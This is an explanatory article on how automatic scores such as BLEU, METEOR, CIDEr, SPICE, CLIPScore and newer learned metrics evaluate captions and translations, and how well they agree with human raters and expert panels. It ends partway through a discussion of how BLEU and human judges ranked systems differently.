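# Automatic Caption Scores, Human Judgement and Small Expert Panels

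## How captions and translations are scored

An image captioning system writes a short description of a picture, and related systems describe video clips or sounds. A machine translation system translates text from one language into another. People who build these systems often need to know whether a new version is better than the last. Having people read thousands of outputs every time costs too much and takes too long, so for more than twenty years researchers have relied on automatic scores, which are formulas, and more recently trained models, that assign a number to an output.

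Most automatic scores for captions and translations compare the output being judged, the candidate, with one or more texts that people wrote for the same input, the references. The score is meant to approximate a reader's opinion, but automatic scores often rank outputs differently from human readers. Some researchers therefore ask a small group of trained raters, an expert panel, to grade a sample of outputs by hand. Others prompt a general AI model to do the grading. Researchers disagree about which of these measures to trust, and much of the disagreement stems from what the automatic scores compute.

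A picture can be described correctly in many ways, whereas speech captions, the on-screen text of spoken words on television, have something close to one right answer.

### One input, many correct outputs

*Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) shows one picture with three valid captions that share no content words. One reads "Lego figures in the middle of the desert", another mentions a pyramid with statues of ancient kings, and the third mentions some people and a dog in front of an old monument. The best caption depends on who wants it and why. The Lego caption might suit the toy company's Instagram account, and the pyramid caption a travel guide. A blind reader needs a caption that can replace the picture, while a newspaper caption usually adds something to a picture the reader can see. Most captioning research assumes that the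 caption should replace the picture, often without saying so.

Translation is narrower, because the source text fixes what the output must convey, but the wording can still vary. "Il pleut des cordes" can become "it's pouring" or "it is raining heavily", and a translator could defend either. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) found that human translators rendered even the names in a text identically only about 80% of the time for French and Spanish, and around 60% for Arabic and Chinese.

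The usual remedy is to collect more references. COCO, Microsoft's large collection of everyday photographs, has five human captions per picture, and 40 for each of 5,000 test pictures. In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) gathered 50 captions for each of 1,000 photographs and 500 clip-art scenes. Most of the scores they tried agreed better with human judgements as the number of references grew. Even 50 captions, though, do not cover everything a person could correctly write about a photograph.

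### BLEU, worked through

BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"), developed at IBM in the early 2000s, is the best known of the overlap scores, which are automatic scores based on shared words or word sequences. Its premise is that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU compares the two using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

For each length n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the precision p_n, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. To keep repeated words from inflating the precision, BLEU clips the count of each n-gram at the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference. Without clipping, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would have a unigram precision of 7/7 against the reference "the cat is on the mat". "The" occurs twice in that reference, so clipping lowers the precision to 2/7.

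Precision alone would favour very short candidates, which have few chances to go wrong. A brevity penalty BP corrects for this. With c for the length of the candidate and r for the length of the closest reference:

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions.

For example, a photograph might have the human-written reference caption "a man is riding a horse on the beach". One system's caption gets wrong what the man is riding, while another's is acceptable but worded differently from the reference.

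| | "a man is riding a bike on the beach" | "someone on horseback by the sea" |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ (single words) | 8/9 | 2/6 |
| p₂ (pairs) | 6/8 | 0/5 |
| p₃ (triples) | 4/7 | 0/4 |
| p₄ (runs of four) | 2/6 | 0/3 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.61 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the wrong caption, "bike" prevents one word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four from matching. The product of the precisions is 8/63, or about 0.127, and its fourth root is 0.60. The acceptable caption shares only "on" and "the" with the reference. It shares no pair of words, so the product is zero despite the single-word matches. NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit for language processing, also returns 0 whenever some n-gram length has no match.

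Adding a second reference from another person, "a rider on horseback by the sea", reverses the ranking. The acceptable caption's precisions rise to 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, its brevity penalty rises to 0.85, and its BLEU score rises from 0 to 0.64. The wrong caption's score stays at 0.60.

The example is a little unfair to BLEU, whose designers meant it for whole test sets. Papineni and colleagues add up the clipped matches over all sentences before dividing, and they also compute the brevity penalty over the whole set. Among several hundred sentences, some run of four words nearly always matches, so sentences without such a match don't reduce the overall score to zero. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, warned that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless for the reason shown in the table.

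### ROUGE, METEOR, CIDEr, SPICE and CLIPScore

Chin-Yew Lin presented ROUGE, originally a tool for grading summaries, in *ROUGE* (2004). BLEU measures how much of the candidate occurs in the reference, while ROUGE chiefly measures recall, which is how much of the reference occurs in the candidate. Of its several variants, ROUGE-N counts n-grams, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. That series covers 8 of the reference's 9 words for the bike caption and 2 of 9 for the horseback caption.

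Banerjee and Lavie's METEOR matches individual words in the candidate and reference, starting with identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. It computes precision P (matched words over candidate words) and recall R (matched words over reference words), and combines them with most of the weight on recall: Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P). To penalise scrambled word order, it groups the matched words into chunks, which are unbroken stretches in the same order in both texts, and sets the penalty at 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³. The final score is Fmean × (1 − penalty). If function words such as "on" count as matches, the bike caption gets 0.88 and the horseback caption 0.11. The horseback caption's score is better than zero, but the two captions are still ranked in the wrong order because WordNet does not list "sea" and "beach" as synonyms.

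Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr specifically for scoring captions. It gives each n-gram a weight that rises with its frequency in the sentence and falls with its frequency across the collection. To reduce the weight of common n-grams, CIDEr uses the logarithm of the total number of pictures divided by the number whose references contain the n-gram. Among 1,000 pictures, a phrase that appears in the references for 500 gets a factor of log 2, about 0.7, and a phrase that appears for five gets log 200, about 5.3. So "riding a horse" normally has a much higher weight than "a man is". The weights for each sentence form a vector. CIDEr takes the cosine of the angle between the candidate's vector and each reference's vector, averages over the references, and then averages over n-gram lengths 1 to 4. A candidate scores well when it resembles what most people wrote, but Vedantam and colleagues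 acknowledge that the caption most like a typical human one is often not the one people like best. Public leaderboards mostly use a variant, CIDEr-D, which adds clipping and a length penalty to make the score harder to game. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen and colleagues, 2015) adopted it for the COCO evaluation server.

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares scene graphs instead of word sequences. It parses the candidate and the references into propositions about the objects in each text, their attributes and the relations between them. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the candidate's propositions that match the references, and the share of the references' propositions that match the candidate. It doesn't take account of grammar or the picture. The horse reference would give five propositions: man, horse, beach, man riding horse, man on beach.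 The bike caption also gives five, and three of them match if the parser attaches "on the beach" to the man, for a score of 0.6. If the parser attaches it to the horse and the bike instead, only two match and the score is 0.4. "Man riding bike" gets no partial credit for sharing the man and the riding with "man riding horse".

CLIPScore does use the picture, and needs no reference, which makes it a reference-free score. Hessel and colleagues introduced it in *CLIPScore* (2021). It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP turns a picture into a vector v and a text into a vector c, and its training pushes matching pairs close together. The formula, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) restates it, is:

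CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The result can range from 0 to 2.5, but cosines between pictures and texts are usually low. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, measured an average score of 0.782 for human captions on COCO, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.31. Researchers grade a whole system by averaging the scores of all picture-caption pairs. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) also describes RefCLIPScore, a version that combines the CLIPScore with the candidate's similarity to the closest human caption.

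Researchers have proposed many more scores than these. Berger and colleagues found 71 scores across 314 papers on English image captioning, but the vast majority of the papers used only BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE.

### Scores that learn from ratings

The formulas above contain numbers that people chose. For example, Banerjee and Lavie chose the 9 and the cube in METEOR by experimenting on separate data. A learned score replaces such choices with training. Researchers fit a model to predict people's ratings of a set of outputs, then apply it to unrated outputs.

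Polos is a learned score for captions, trained on Polaris, a dataset of 131,000 judgements from 550 people. It takes the picture, the candidate caption and the reference captions as input. COMET is a well-known learned score for translation.

Berger and colleagues built a simple learned score, a weighted sum of nine existing ones. They put all nine on the same 0-to-1 range, then used linear regression to find the weights that best fit the Polaris ratings. The weights included 0.55 for Polos, 0.40 for BLIP2Score, 0.07 for BLEU with single words and −0.15 for CIDEr. Several of the nine scores measure nearly the same thing, and the regression uses negative weights to offset the double counting, so CIDEr's negative weight does not mean that people dislike captions with a high CIDEr.

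A learned score predicts the taste of the people who supplied its ratings, on the kind of output that they rated.

### Testing a score against people

To test an automatic score, researchers have people rate a set of outputs, compute the score for the same outputs, and measure how closely the ratings and scores correlate.

People rate captions and translations in three main ways. On a fixed scale, the rater gives each output a grade. For the Flickr 8K photographs, raters used a scale from 1 ("unrelated to the image") to 4 ("without any errors"). In a side-by-side choice, the rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. In error marking, which is common in translation, the rater marks each faulty stretch of text and grades how serious the fault is, and a formula turns these marks into a score.

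Vedantam and colleagues argue that a comparison is easier to make than an absolute grade from 1 to 5. Workers in their study saw a human caption and two candidates, but not the picture, and chose the candidate more similar to the human caption. The natural test for side-by-side data is accuracy, which is how often the preferred candidate also gets the higher score.

For grades, the usual test is a correlation coefficient. Pearson's r measures how close the points come to a straight line when one plots the score x against the human grade y:

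r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y. The value is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 when the points lie exactly on a falling line. A few extreme points can largely determine the value.

Kendall's τ (tau) looks only at order. It goes through all pairs of outputs and counts the pairs that the score and the people put in the same order, C, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, D:

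τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Five captions make ten pairs. If two rankings order seven pairs the same way and three the opposite way, τ is 0.4. Without ties, a τ of 0.45 means that the rankings agree on about 72 pairs in 100. Grades from 1 to 4 produce many ties, which the variants τ-b and τ-c handle differently.

Papineni and colleagues ran an early test of BLEU on translations from Chinese. They took 50 sentences, each translated into English by three machines and two people, and asked 20 judges to grade all 250 translations from 1 to 5. The Pearson correlation between BLEU and the average grades was 0.99 for the ten judges who knew only English and 0.96 for the ten native speakers of Chinese. These correlations are high for a formula that counts word matches, but each rests on just five points, one per translator. If the two human translators scored well above the machines on both measures,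 as one would expect in 2002, that gap alone would produce a correlation close to 1.

### System level and item level

The five points in that test were averages over 50 sentences. A correlation between such averages, each for a whole system, is called system-level. An item-level correlation compares the score and the human grade for single outputs. The two can differ greatly for the same score on the same data.

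Banerjee and Lavie computed both using seven systems' translations of 920 Chinese sentences. Two judges had graded every translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and for fluency, and the average of these grades was the human score. All figures are Pearson correlations, and the item-level ones are averages over the seven systems.

| Score | System level | Item level |
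|---|---|---|
| Precision of single words | 0.752 | 0.286 |
| Recall of single words | 0.941 | 0.320 |
| Fmean | 0.952 | 0.327 |
| METEOR | 0.964 | 0.331 |

METEOR's average scores for the seven systems have a nearly linear relationship with the judges' averages, but the metric is poor at identifying a system's better sentences. Averaging explains the difference. If the score for a sentence equals its quality plus a random error that is independent between sentences, a correlation of 0.33 implies errors nearly three times as large as the spread in quality. Averaging over 920 sentences reduces the error by a factor of √920, about 30, to less than a tenth of that spread, so differences between systems become clear. The calculation does not hold for errors shared by all of a system's outputs, such as a low score for every caption in an unusual style, because averaging does not remove them.

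So a developer may be able to use a score to judge which of two similar systems is better, even if that score would be nearly useless for deciding whether a particular caption is fit to publish.

Which score looks best can also depend on the level. Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE at system level on the 15 entries to the 2015 COCO captioning challenge plus a set of human captions. The Pearson correlation with human judgements of overall quality was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr. At item level, on Flickr 8K, the Kendall correlations were 0.45 for SPICE, 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.42 for METEOR. The two sets of figures can't be compared directly because they use different data and different coefficients, but SPICE led by a wide margin at system level and only slightly at item level.

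Item-level correlations are weak partly because individual human grades are noisy. Raters differ in how strict they are and sometimes disagree. When Banerjee and Lavie used grades that a group at MITRE, a US research organisation, had normalised to reduce this noise, METEOR's item-level correlation on the Chinese data rose from 0.331 to 0.365. Anderson and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.73 between human raters on Flickr 8K, which gives a rough idea of how high a metric's correlation could reasonably go.

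Newer scores agree somewhat better with human judgement. Berger and colleagues reran the main caption scores on the Flickr 8K expert ratings and found item-level Kendall correlations of 0.31 for BLEU-4, 0.44 for CIDEr, 0.51 for CLIPScore and 0.56 for Polos. Their own combination of nine scores reached 0.585. Polos and the combination were trained on the separate Polaris ratings, so this test measured their agreement with people whose ratings were not used in training. Sarto and colleagues compared more scores on several sets of ratings, and no score came first on all of them.

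## The case for relying on automatic scores

People who favour automatic scores accept that a score often misjudges individual outputs. They argue that developers mostly need to compare systems, and that a score can do this well, and more cheaply and quickly than any group of raters.

### Cheap, fast and repeatable

Papineni and colleagues argued for automatic scores when they introduced BLEU in 2002. Developers of translation systems tested changes daily and needed to discard bad ideas quickly. A human evaluation could take months, and the raters had to start again with each new version. With an automatic score, developers could pay for reference translations once and reuse them in every later test.

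Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU to substitute for skilled human judges when developers needed quick or frequent evaluations. They expected its errors on single sentences to average out over a test set. BLEU's close agreement with their judges supported this, although the test covered only five translators.

An automatic score is also repeatable. Anyone who runs BLEU with the same settings on the same outputs and references gets the same number, so a team can compare today's system with last year's. Some research would hardly be possible without automatic scores, such as a search over hundreds of network designs, each of which must be evaluated.

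Even critics of automatic scores have found them useful for some purposes. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) tested a wide range of scores on systems that generate text. It found that the scores only weakly reflect human judgements of single outputs, but that they are reliable for comparing whole systems and useful for finding cases that a system handles poorly.

Human evaluations are often weak too. Every captioning paper from 2010 to 2014 that Berger and colleagues surveyed included a human evaluation, but the practice declined after large caption collections such as COCO appeared. Of all 314 papers in the survey, 94 included a human evaluation, and only 19 of those reported whether the differences were statistically significant.

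### Bias and variance

The statistical argument for automatic scores separates two kinds of error. Variance is the scatter that comes from having only a limited sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the error that remains however large the sample is. For the average squared error of an estimate, the two add up:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose systems A and B have true qualities q_A and q_B, the average grades that unlimited human judgements would give them. With n independent human grades per system, the estimate of the gap q_A − q_B is unbiased by definition and has a variance of 2σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of single grades. An automatic score, converted to the same scale, measures q_A + b_A for A and q_B + b_B for B, where b_A and b_B are its biases. On thousands of outputs its variance is small, so nearly all of the squared error in its estimate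 of the gap is (b_A − b_B)², which is zero when the two biases are equal.

If one ignores the score's own variance, the raters and the score do equally well when

n = 2σ² / (b_A − b_B)²

In the translation data discussed below, single grades on a scale from 0 to 100 typically have a standard deviation of about 29. If an automatic score's biases for the two systems being compared differ by 2 points, raters need about 420 grades per system to match its accuracy, or about 67 if the biases differ by 5 points.

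Developers usually care more about which system is better than about the size of the gap. The table below gives the chance of choosing the worse system when A is truly 3 points better than B. It assumes normally distributed errors and a score whose measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Measure | Average gap measured | Standard deviation | Chance of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
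| 50 human grades per system | 3 | 5.8 | 30% |
| 600 human grades per system | 3 | 1.7 | 4% |
| Score that favours B by 2 points | 1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Score that favours B by 4 points | −1 | 0.5 | 98% |

The score in the third row understates A's lead by two thirds but still correctly puts A ahead more often than 600 human grades would. The score in the last row is almost always wrong, and a larger test set would make it wrong even more often.

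Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured how large these errors are in practice. They used four years of results from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers collect human grades for the competing systems. The data covered 261 systems translating into English, which made 1,324 pairs. Because they were interested in wrong choices, they needed a different formula from the one for squared error:

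observed error = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

For each pair, the bias is 0 if the score would rank the better system higher given unlimited test data, and 1 if it would rank the worse one higher. The variance is how often a limited test set reverses that ranking. The factor c₁ is 1 when the bias is 0, and −1 when the bias is 1, because a reversal then corrects a mistake. The noise term accounts for errors in the human evaluation, which supplies the "right" answers but sometimes ranks the wrong system higher. Wei and Jia estimated each term by randomly resampling the data thousands of times.

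BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model computes for the words of the candidate and the reference. It disagreed with the human choice on 10.2% of pairs, with 8.6 percentage points from bias and 1.3 from variance. BLEU disagreed on 14.1%, with 12.7 points from bias and 0.7 from variance. A repeat of the human evaluation would have disagreed with the human choice on 6.5% of pairs, mostly because of variance. More test sentences would therefore reduce BLEU's error only slightly, whereas each additional grade makes human evaluation more accurate.

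On average, BERTScore was as accurate as a human evaluation with 600 grades per system. Wei and Jia also calculated how accurate a perfect annotator would be, one who always gives an output the average grade that many raters would give it. BERTScore was as accurate as 300 grades from such an annotator. Even a perfect annotator grades only a sample of a system's translations, which vary in quality, so detecting a difference of 1 point with about 90% accuracy would take at least 10,000 grades. The top five Chinese-to-English systems at WMT in 2019 were less than 3 points apart.

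In the 2020 edition, the first human evaluation of one pair of systems contradicted most of the automatic scores, but a second human evaluation supported them. A single case proves little, but this is what we would expect if the raters' error came from sampling.

### When the biases differ

The argument fails when the score's bias favours the worse system over the better one by more than the true gap between them. The most likely cause is that the systems are of different kinds. For instance, an overlap score penalises free paraphrase. Two versions of one system probably paraphrase about equally often, so the penalty roughly cancels, but it may not cancel between a system that closely imitates the references and one that paraphrases more freely.

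Automatic scores are strongest when a developer compares close variants of one system, where human grades are weakest because the gaps are small. Wei and Jia note that an automatic score may be the only evidence available here. With BERTScore, the difference was statistically significant in more than half of the pairs for which human grades showed no significant difference. However, significance only rules out chance, and a consistent bias can produce it as easily as a real improvement can.

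The size of the bias also depends on the task. Wei and Jia repeated their analysis on text summaries, with 17 systems and three expert judgements for each output. The best scores disagreed with the experts on 29.6% of pairs, nearly all because of bias, and BERTScore disagreed on 33.0%. No score came close to the experts, however few expert judgements Wei and Jia used. A score that has done well on translation therefore needs testing again before it is used for another task.

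The calculation also treats the average human grade as the truth. For WMT, those grades came from crowd workers and researchers. Measured against professional linguists, crowd workers have their own biases, and automatic scores can agree with the linguists more closely than crowd workers do.

### Scores with smaller errors

More test data does not remove bias, so supporters of automatic scores have to build better ones. Most of the recent caption scores are trained on human ratings, and several groups have reported gains since 2025.

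EnsembEval, a combination of nine scores by Berger and colleagues, is the simplest of them. It had the highest correlation on all five datasets they tested. Apart from Flickr8K-Expert, these were Composite (0.617) and Polaris (0.588), both by Kendall's τ-c, Flickr8K-CF (0.387, Kendall's τ-b) and THumB (0.466, Pearson's r). Its lead over the next best score ranged from 0.002 to 0.021. A similar combination of the five most popular scores reached only 0.437 on Flickr8K-Expert, about the same as CIDEr alone, so the gain depends on including different kinds of scores.

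Berger and colleagues looked at captions on which the combined score did better than its component scores. One correctly mentions a blanket that none of the references mention. Polos, which relies partly on the references, gave it a low score, and BLIP2Score, which compares the caption only with the picture, gave it a high one. People rated it in between, as they often do when a caption is accurate but dwells on something they would have left out. The combined score was closest to the human rating.

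Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*, collected more ratings. Their dataset, Spica, has 333,397 judgements from 2,360 people on 75,535 pictures, about two and a half times as many judgements as Polaris. They used it to train Pearl, which compares the candidate caption with the picture and with each reference separately. Pearl averages the picture score with the highest reference score, or uses the picture score alone if there are no references.

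Hirano and colleagues built Pearl without a large language model because, they argue, such models tend to favour text they generated themselves and are slow. In their timings, BLEU processed the test data in under 36 seconds and Polos took about two minutes.

BEiTScore also scores captions without a large language model, and is designed to work without references. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) built it from a model that answers questions about pictures. They first trained it to tell correct captions from corrupted ones, in which, for example, a language model had changed the number of objects or swapped who was doing what to whom. Then they trained it on human ratings. The larger version has about 675 million parameters. EXPERT, a competing score built on a large language model, has 13.4 billion and needs about 31 times as much computation.

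Rigel is built on a fairly small vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026), in *RIGEL*, observed that a model asked for a grade from 1 to 5 has to pick it from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, almost all of them irrelevant. They replaced the model's output layer with a small network with five outputs, and trained that network to reproduce the model's own grades. Then they kept the network fixed and trained the rest of the model on human ratings. This second stage raised the correlation on Flickr8K-Expert from 0.226 to 0.599.

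The table gives correlations with human ratings on four datasets. The coefficient is Kendall's τ-c, except for Flickr8K-CF, where it is Kendall's τ-b.

| Score | References | Flickr8K-Expert | Flickr8K-CF | Composite | Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembEval | yes | 0.585 | 0.387 | 0.617 | – |
| Pearl | yes | 0.586 | 0.386 | 0.604 | 0.554 |
| Pearl | no | 0.566 | 0.378 | 0.584 | 0.530 |
| BEiTScore (larger version) | no | 0.602 | 0.396 | 0.595 | 0.567 |
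| Rigel | yes | 0.590 | 0.404 | 0.661 | 0.575 |
| Rigel | no | 0.599 | 0.404 | 0.643 | 0.551 |

The figures come from different papers, so small gaps mean little. On Composite, for example, Gomes and colleagues measured 0.518 for CLIPScore, while Koyama and colleagues measured 0.538. The improvement over older scores is much larger, since CIDEr reaches only 0.44 on Flickr8K-Expert. BEiTScore and Rigel also do well without references, which matters because collecting references is one of the main costs of automatic scoring.

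Rigel can also score video captions. On VATEX-EVAL, a set of rated video captions, its Kendall's τ-b was 0.456 with one reference and 0.508 with nine. On ActivityNet-Fact, which tests whether captions are factually correct, its Pearson correlation for whole paragraphs was 0.678, against 0.566 for G-VEval, a prompted model judge. On a similar set of cooking videos, G-VEval had the higher correlation, 0.724 against Rigel's 0.654.

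All of these are correlations at the item level, and for pictures they remain below the correlation of 0.73 between human raters on Flickr8K. They do not directly test the statistical argument, which depends on how much a score's bias varies between systems. Smaller errors on single captions limit how much the bias can vary, but the remaining errors could still fall mainly on one system.

### The trouble with short captions

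Gomes and colleagues themselves doubt that the usual rating datasets are enough to evaluate an automatic score. Those datasets contain mostly short captions, and the ratings mainly reflect whether a caption fits the picture overall. Current vision-language models write much longer descriptions, and Sarto and colleagues warn that conventional scores may no longer be reliable for these.

Gomes and colleagues trained a version of their own score, BEiTScore, without the first training stage, which uses corrupted captions. On the six rating datasets they used, its correlations were at most 0.024 lower than those of the full version, and on Composite they were identical. The difference was much greater on Winoground, a test in which each item has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. The full version matched all the pictures and captions correctly in 34.5%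 of cases, compared with 27.0% for the reduced version and 85.5% for people.

Gomes and colleagues also built a test of long captions, called LongCapVLCP. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words) of a text, so they placed errors after that point. CLIPScore therefore cannot distinguish the correct caption from the faulty one, and its accuracy was 0%. The larger BEiTScore reached 90.7% and EXPERT 94.3%.

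A supporter of automatic scores can reasonably answer that this weakness came from what the older models could read and from their training data, and that newer models have largely overcome it. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the errors in the long-caption test. Spotting a planted error is easier than weighing several small faults, an omission and some needless detail in a long description, and the test contains no human ratings of such descriptions.

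### Translation scores and human annotators

In translation, the best automatic evaluators now agree with one group of professional annotators about as well as another group does. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, used seven WMT-related test sets for which several groups of people, with no members in common, had judged the same translations. They treated one group's judgements as the truth, then ranked the other groups and the automatic evaluators together by how well they agreed with that group.

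The judgements they took as the truth followed MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a detailed form of error marking. Some of the other groups also used MQM, while others used simpler methods such as ESA (Error Span Annotation), in which annotators mark errors and then give a grade from 0 to 100.

Proietti and colleagues measured agreement by two kinds of accuracy instead of correlation. At system level they used soft pairwise accuracy, which takes account of how clearly one system beats another:

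soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |p_truth − p_evaluator|)

Each p is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the first system is better than the second. An evaluator loses points for a confident result where the truth is uncertain, as well as for choosing the wrong system. The item-level comparison used pairs of translations of the same text and counted how often the evaluator matched the truth on which was better or whether they were tied. Automatic evaluators rarely give exactly equal scores, so an algorithm chose a threshold for each evaluator, below which a difference counted as a tie.

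The table compares the best human group with the best automatic evaluator on each test set. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | System level: human | System level: automatic | Item level: human | Item level: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 92.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| 2022 English–German | 94.5 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
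| 2022 English–Chinese | 87.2 | 87.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 English–German | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 95.5 | 93.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

Human evaluators clearly did better than automatic ones on the 2020 sets, but not on the later sets. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic evaluators, because it picks the best of many of them but the best of only one to six human groups. Many of the system-level gaps are also too small to be statistically significant. Still, Proietti and colleagues got the same overall result when they used other groups' judgements as the ground truth.

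They nevertheless consider it too early to call the automatic evaluators equal to people. The item-level measure may favour evaluators that give continuous scores over people who give a limited set of grades, and some of the human annotations may be poor. On the 2023 English–German set, where only 145 source texts had judgements from every group, BLEU fell into the same statistical cluster as most of the human groups. That result reflects the limits of the test more than the quality of BLEU.

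The translations may also have been too easy to judge. One automatic evaluator in the study scores the translation without the source text, so it can measure fluency but not accuracy. On the 2024 set, it was statistically tied with the human group at system level and did better at item level, 66.4% to 63.8%. That should not be possible if the translations differ much in accuracy.

Comparing automatic evaluators with human annotators is becoming less informative for a related reason. Once an evaluator agrees with the chosen annotators better than other professionals do, further gains are hard to interpret, because the evaluator may have become a better judge of translation or may have learned those annotators' habits and method. Proietti and colleagues recommend harder texts, subjects far from the evaluators' training data, and several annotations per translation so that the annotators can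 reach a consensus. In the later *Towards better measurement of progress in machine translation*, Proietti (2026) had an automatic evaluator compare two translations directly instead of scoring each separately, which made it more accurate on high-quality translations.

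## What automatic scores cannot see

Critics of automatic scores argue that an overlap score measures how closely a caption resembles its references, while a reader wants to know whether the caption is true, mentions what matters and reads well. Overlap scores can correlate well with human grades because captions that resemble their references often have those qualities too. When they don't, the error comes from the formula itself.

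### How overlap scores go wrong

Suppose that, in the photograph from the BLEU example, the man wears a red jacket, the horse is a mare and the sun is setting. The only reference is still "a man is riding a horse on the beach". BLEU-4 then gives these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| a dog is riding a horse on the beach | no | 0.75 |
| a horse on the beach is riding a man | no | 0.64 |
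| a man is riding a bike on the beach | no | 0.60 |
| a man is riding a mare on the beach | yes | 0.60 |
| a man in a red jacket is riding a horse on the beach at sunset | yes | 0.44 |

None of the correct captions here scores higher than a wrong one. "Mare" loses exactly as many matches as "bike" because BLEU checks only whether a word occurs in the reference. The dog caption scores higher than both because "dog" comes near the start of the sentence, where fewer runs of words include it.

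The other common scores do not fix this. METEOR accepts synonyms, but a mare is a kind of horse, so METEOR finds no match for "mare" either. CIDEr gives rare words more weight even when they have no match, and an unmatched word with more weight lengthens the candidate's vector and so lowers the cosine. Since "mare" is much rarer than "bike" in everyday captions, CIDEr would give the correct caption the lower score.

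Anderson and colleagues found similar cases among real COCO captions. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" describe very different pictures but share five words in a row. "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it" describe the same picture but share no words.

The last caption in the table loses points for being informative. The jacket and the sunset are really there, but the reference doesn't mention them, so each extra word lowers the precision. More references help only if one of them mentions the same details.

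Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, tested how people react to such details. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite human captions of COCO photographs into a padded version, which said the same thing at greater length, and a detailed version, which added facts from the picture's other reference captions. For a photograph of three girls playing a video game, the padded text begins "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls", while the detailed text adds that they are playing on a Nintendo Wii. When the two versions were about equally long, the 30 participants clearly preferred the detailed one.

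Kapur and colleagues also measured how well each text distinguishes its picture from others. They computed the text's CLIPScore with its own picture and with 4,999 others, then ranked the pictures by score. The right picture's average rank was 12 for the detailed versions, 27 for the original captions and 34 for the padded ones. Overlap scores do not compare a caption with other pictures, so "A man on a beach" can match the references for hundreds of photographs and earn points on each. CIDEr partly rewards distinctive captions by giving extra weight to rare phrases, but only for details that the reference writers also mentioned.

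### Forty thousand versions of one sentence

BLEU accounts for word order only through matching runs of words. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, worked out how many ways a translation can therefore be reordered without lowering its score. One of their examples is a clumsy machine translation that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane".

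You can cut a sentence between two neighbouring words without losing a match if those words never occur side by side in a reference. A sentence of k words with b matching pairs falls into k − b pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! orders. The example has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 10 matching pairs, so its 8 pieces can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, none of which lowers the BLEU score. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm to the American plane". Some longer sentences had more than 10⁷³ possible orders.

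The score also doesn't depend on which unmatched words a sentence contains. Neither "when" nor "taken" occurs in the four references for this sentence, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not change the score.

Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that the number of possible orders falls as translations improve, because more matching pairs leave fewer pieces to rearrange. Current systems rarely scramble their sentences, so the problem matters less in practice than it did in 2006. But the calculation still shows that translations with the same BLEU score can vary enormously in quality, since readers are unlikely to think all 40,320 versions equally good.

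### When people and scores rank the same systems

These errors can affect some systems more than others and so distort their ranking. Callison-Burch and colleagues looked at a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, in which judges graded seven sets of translations from Arabic. The entry that the judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

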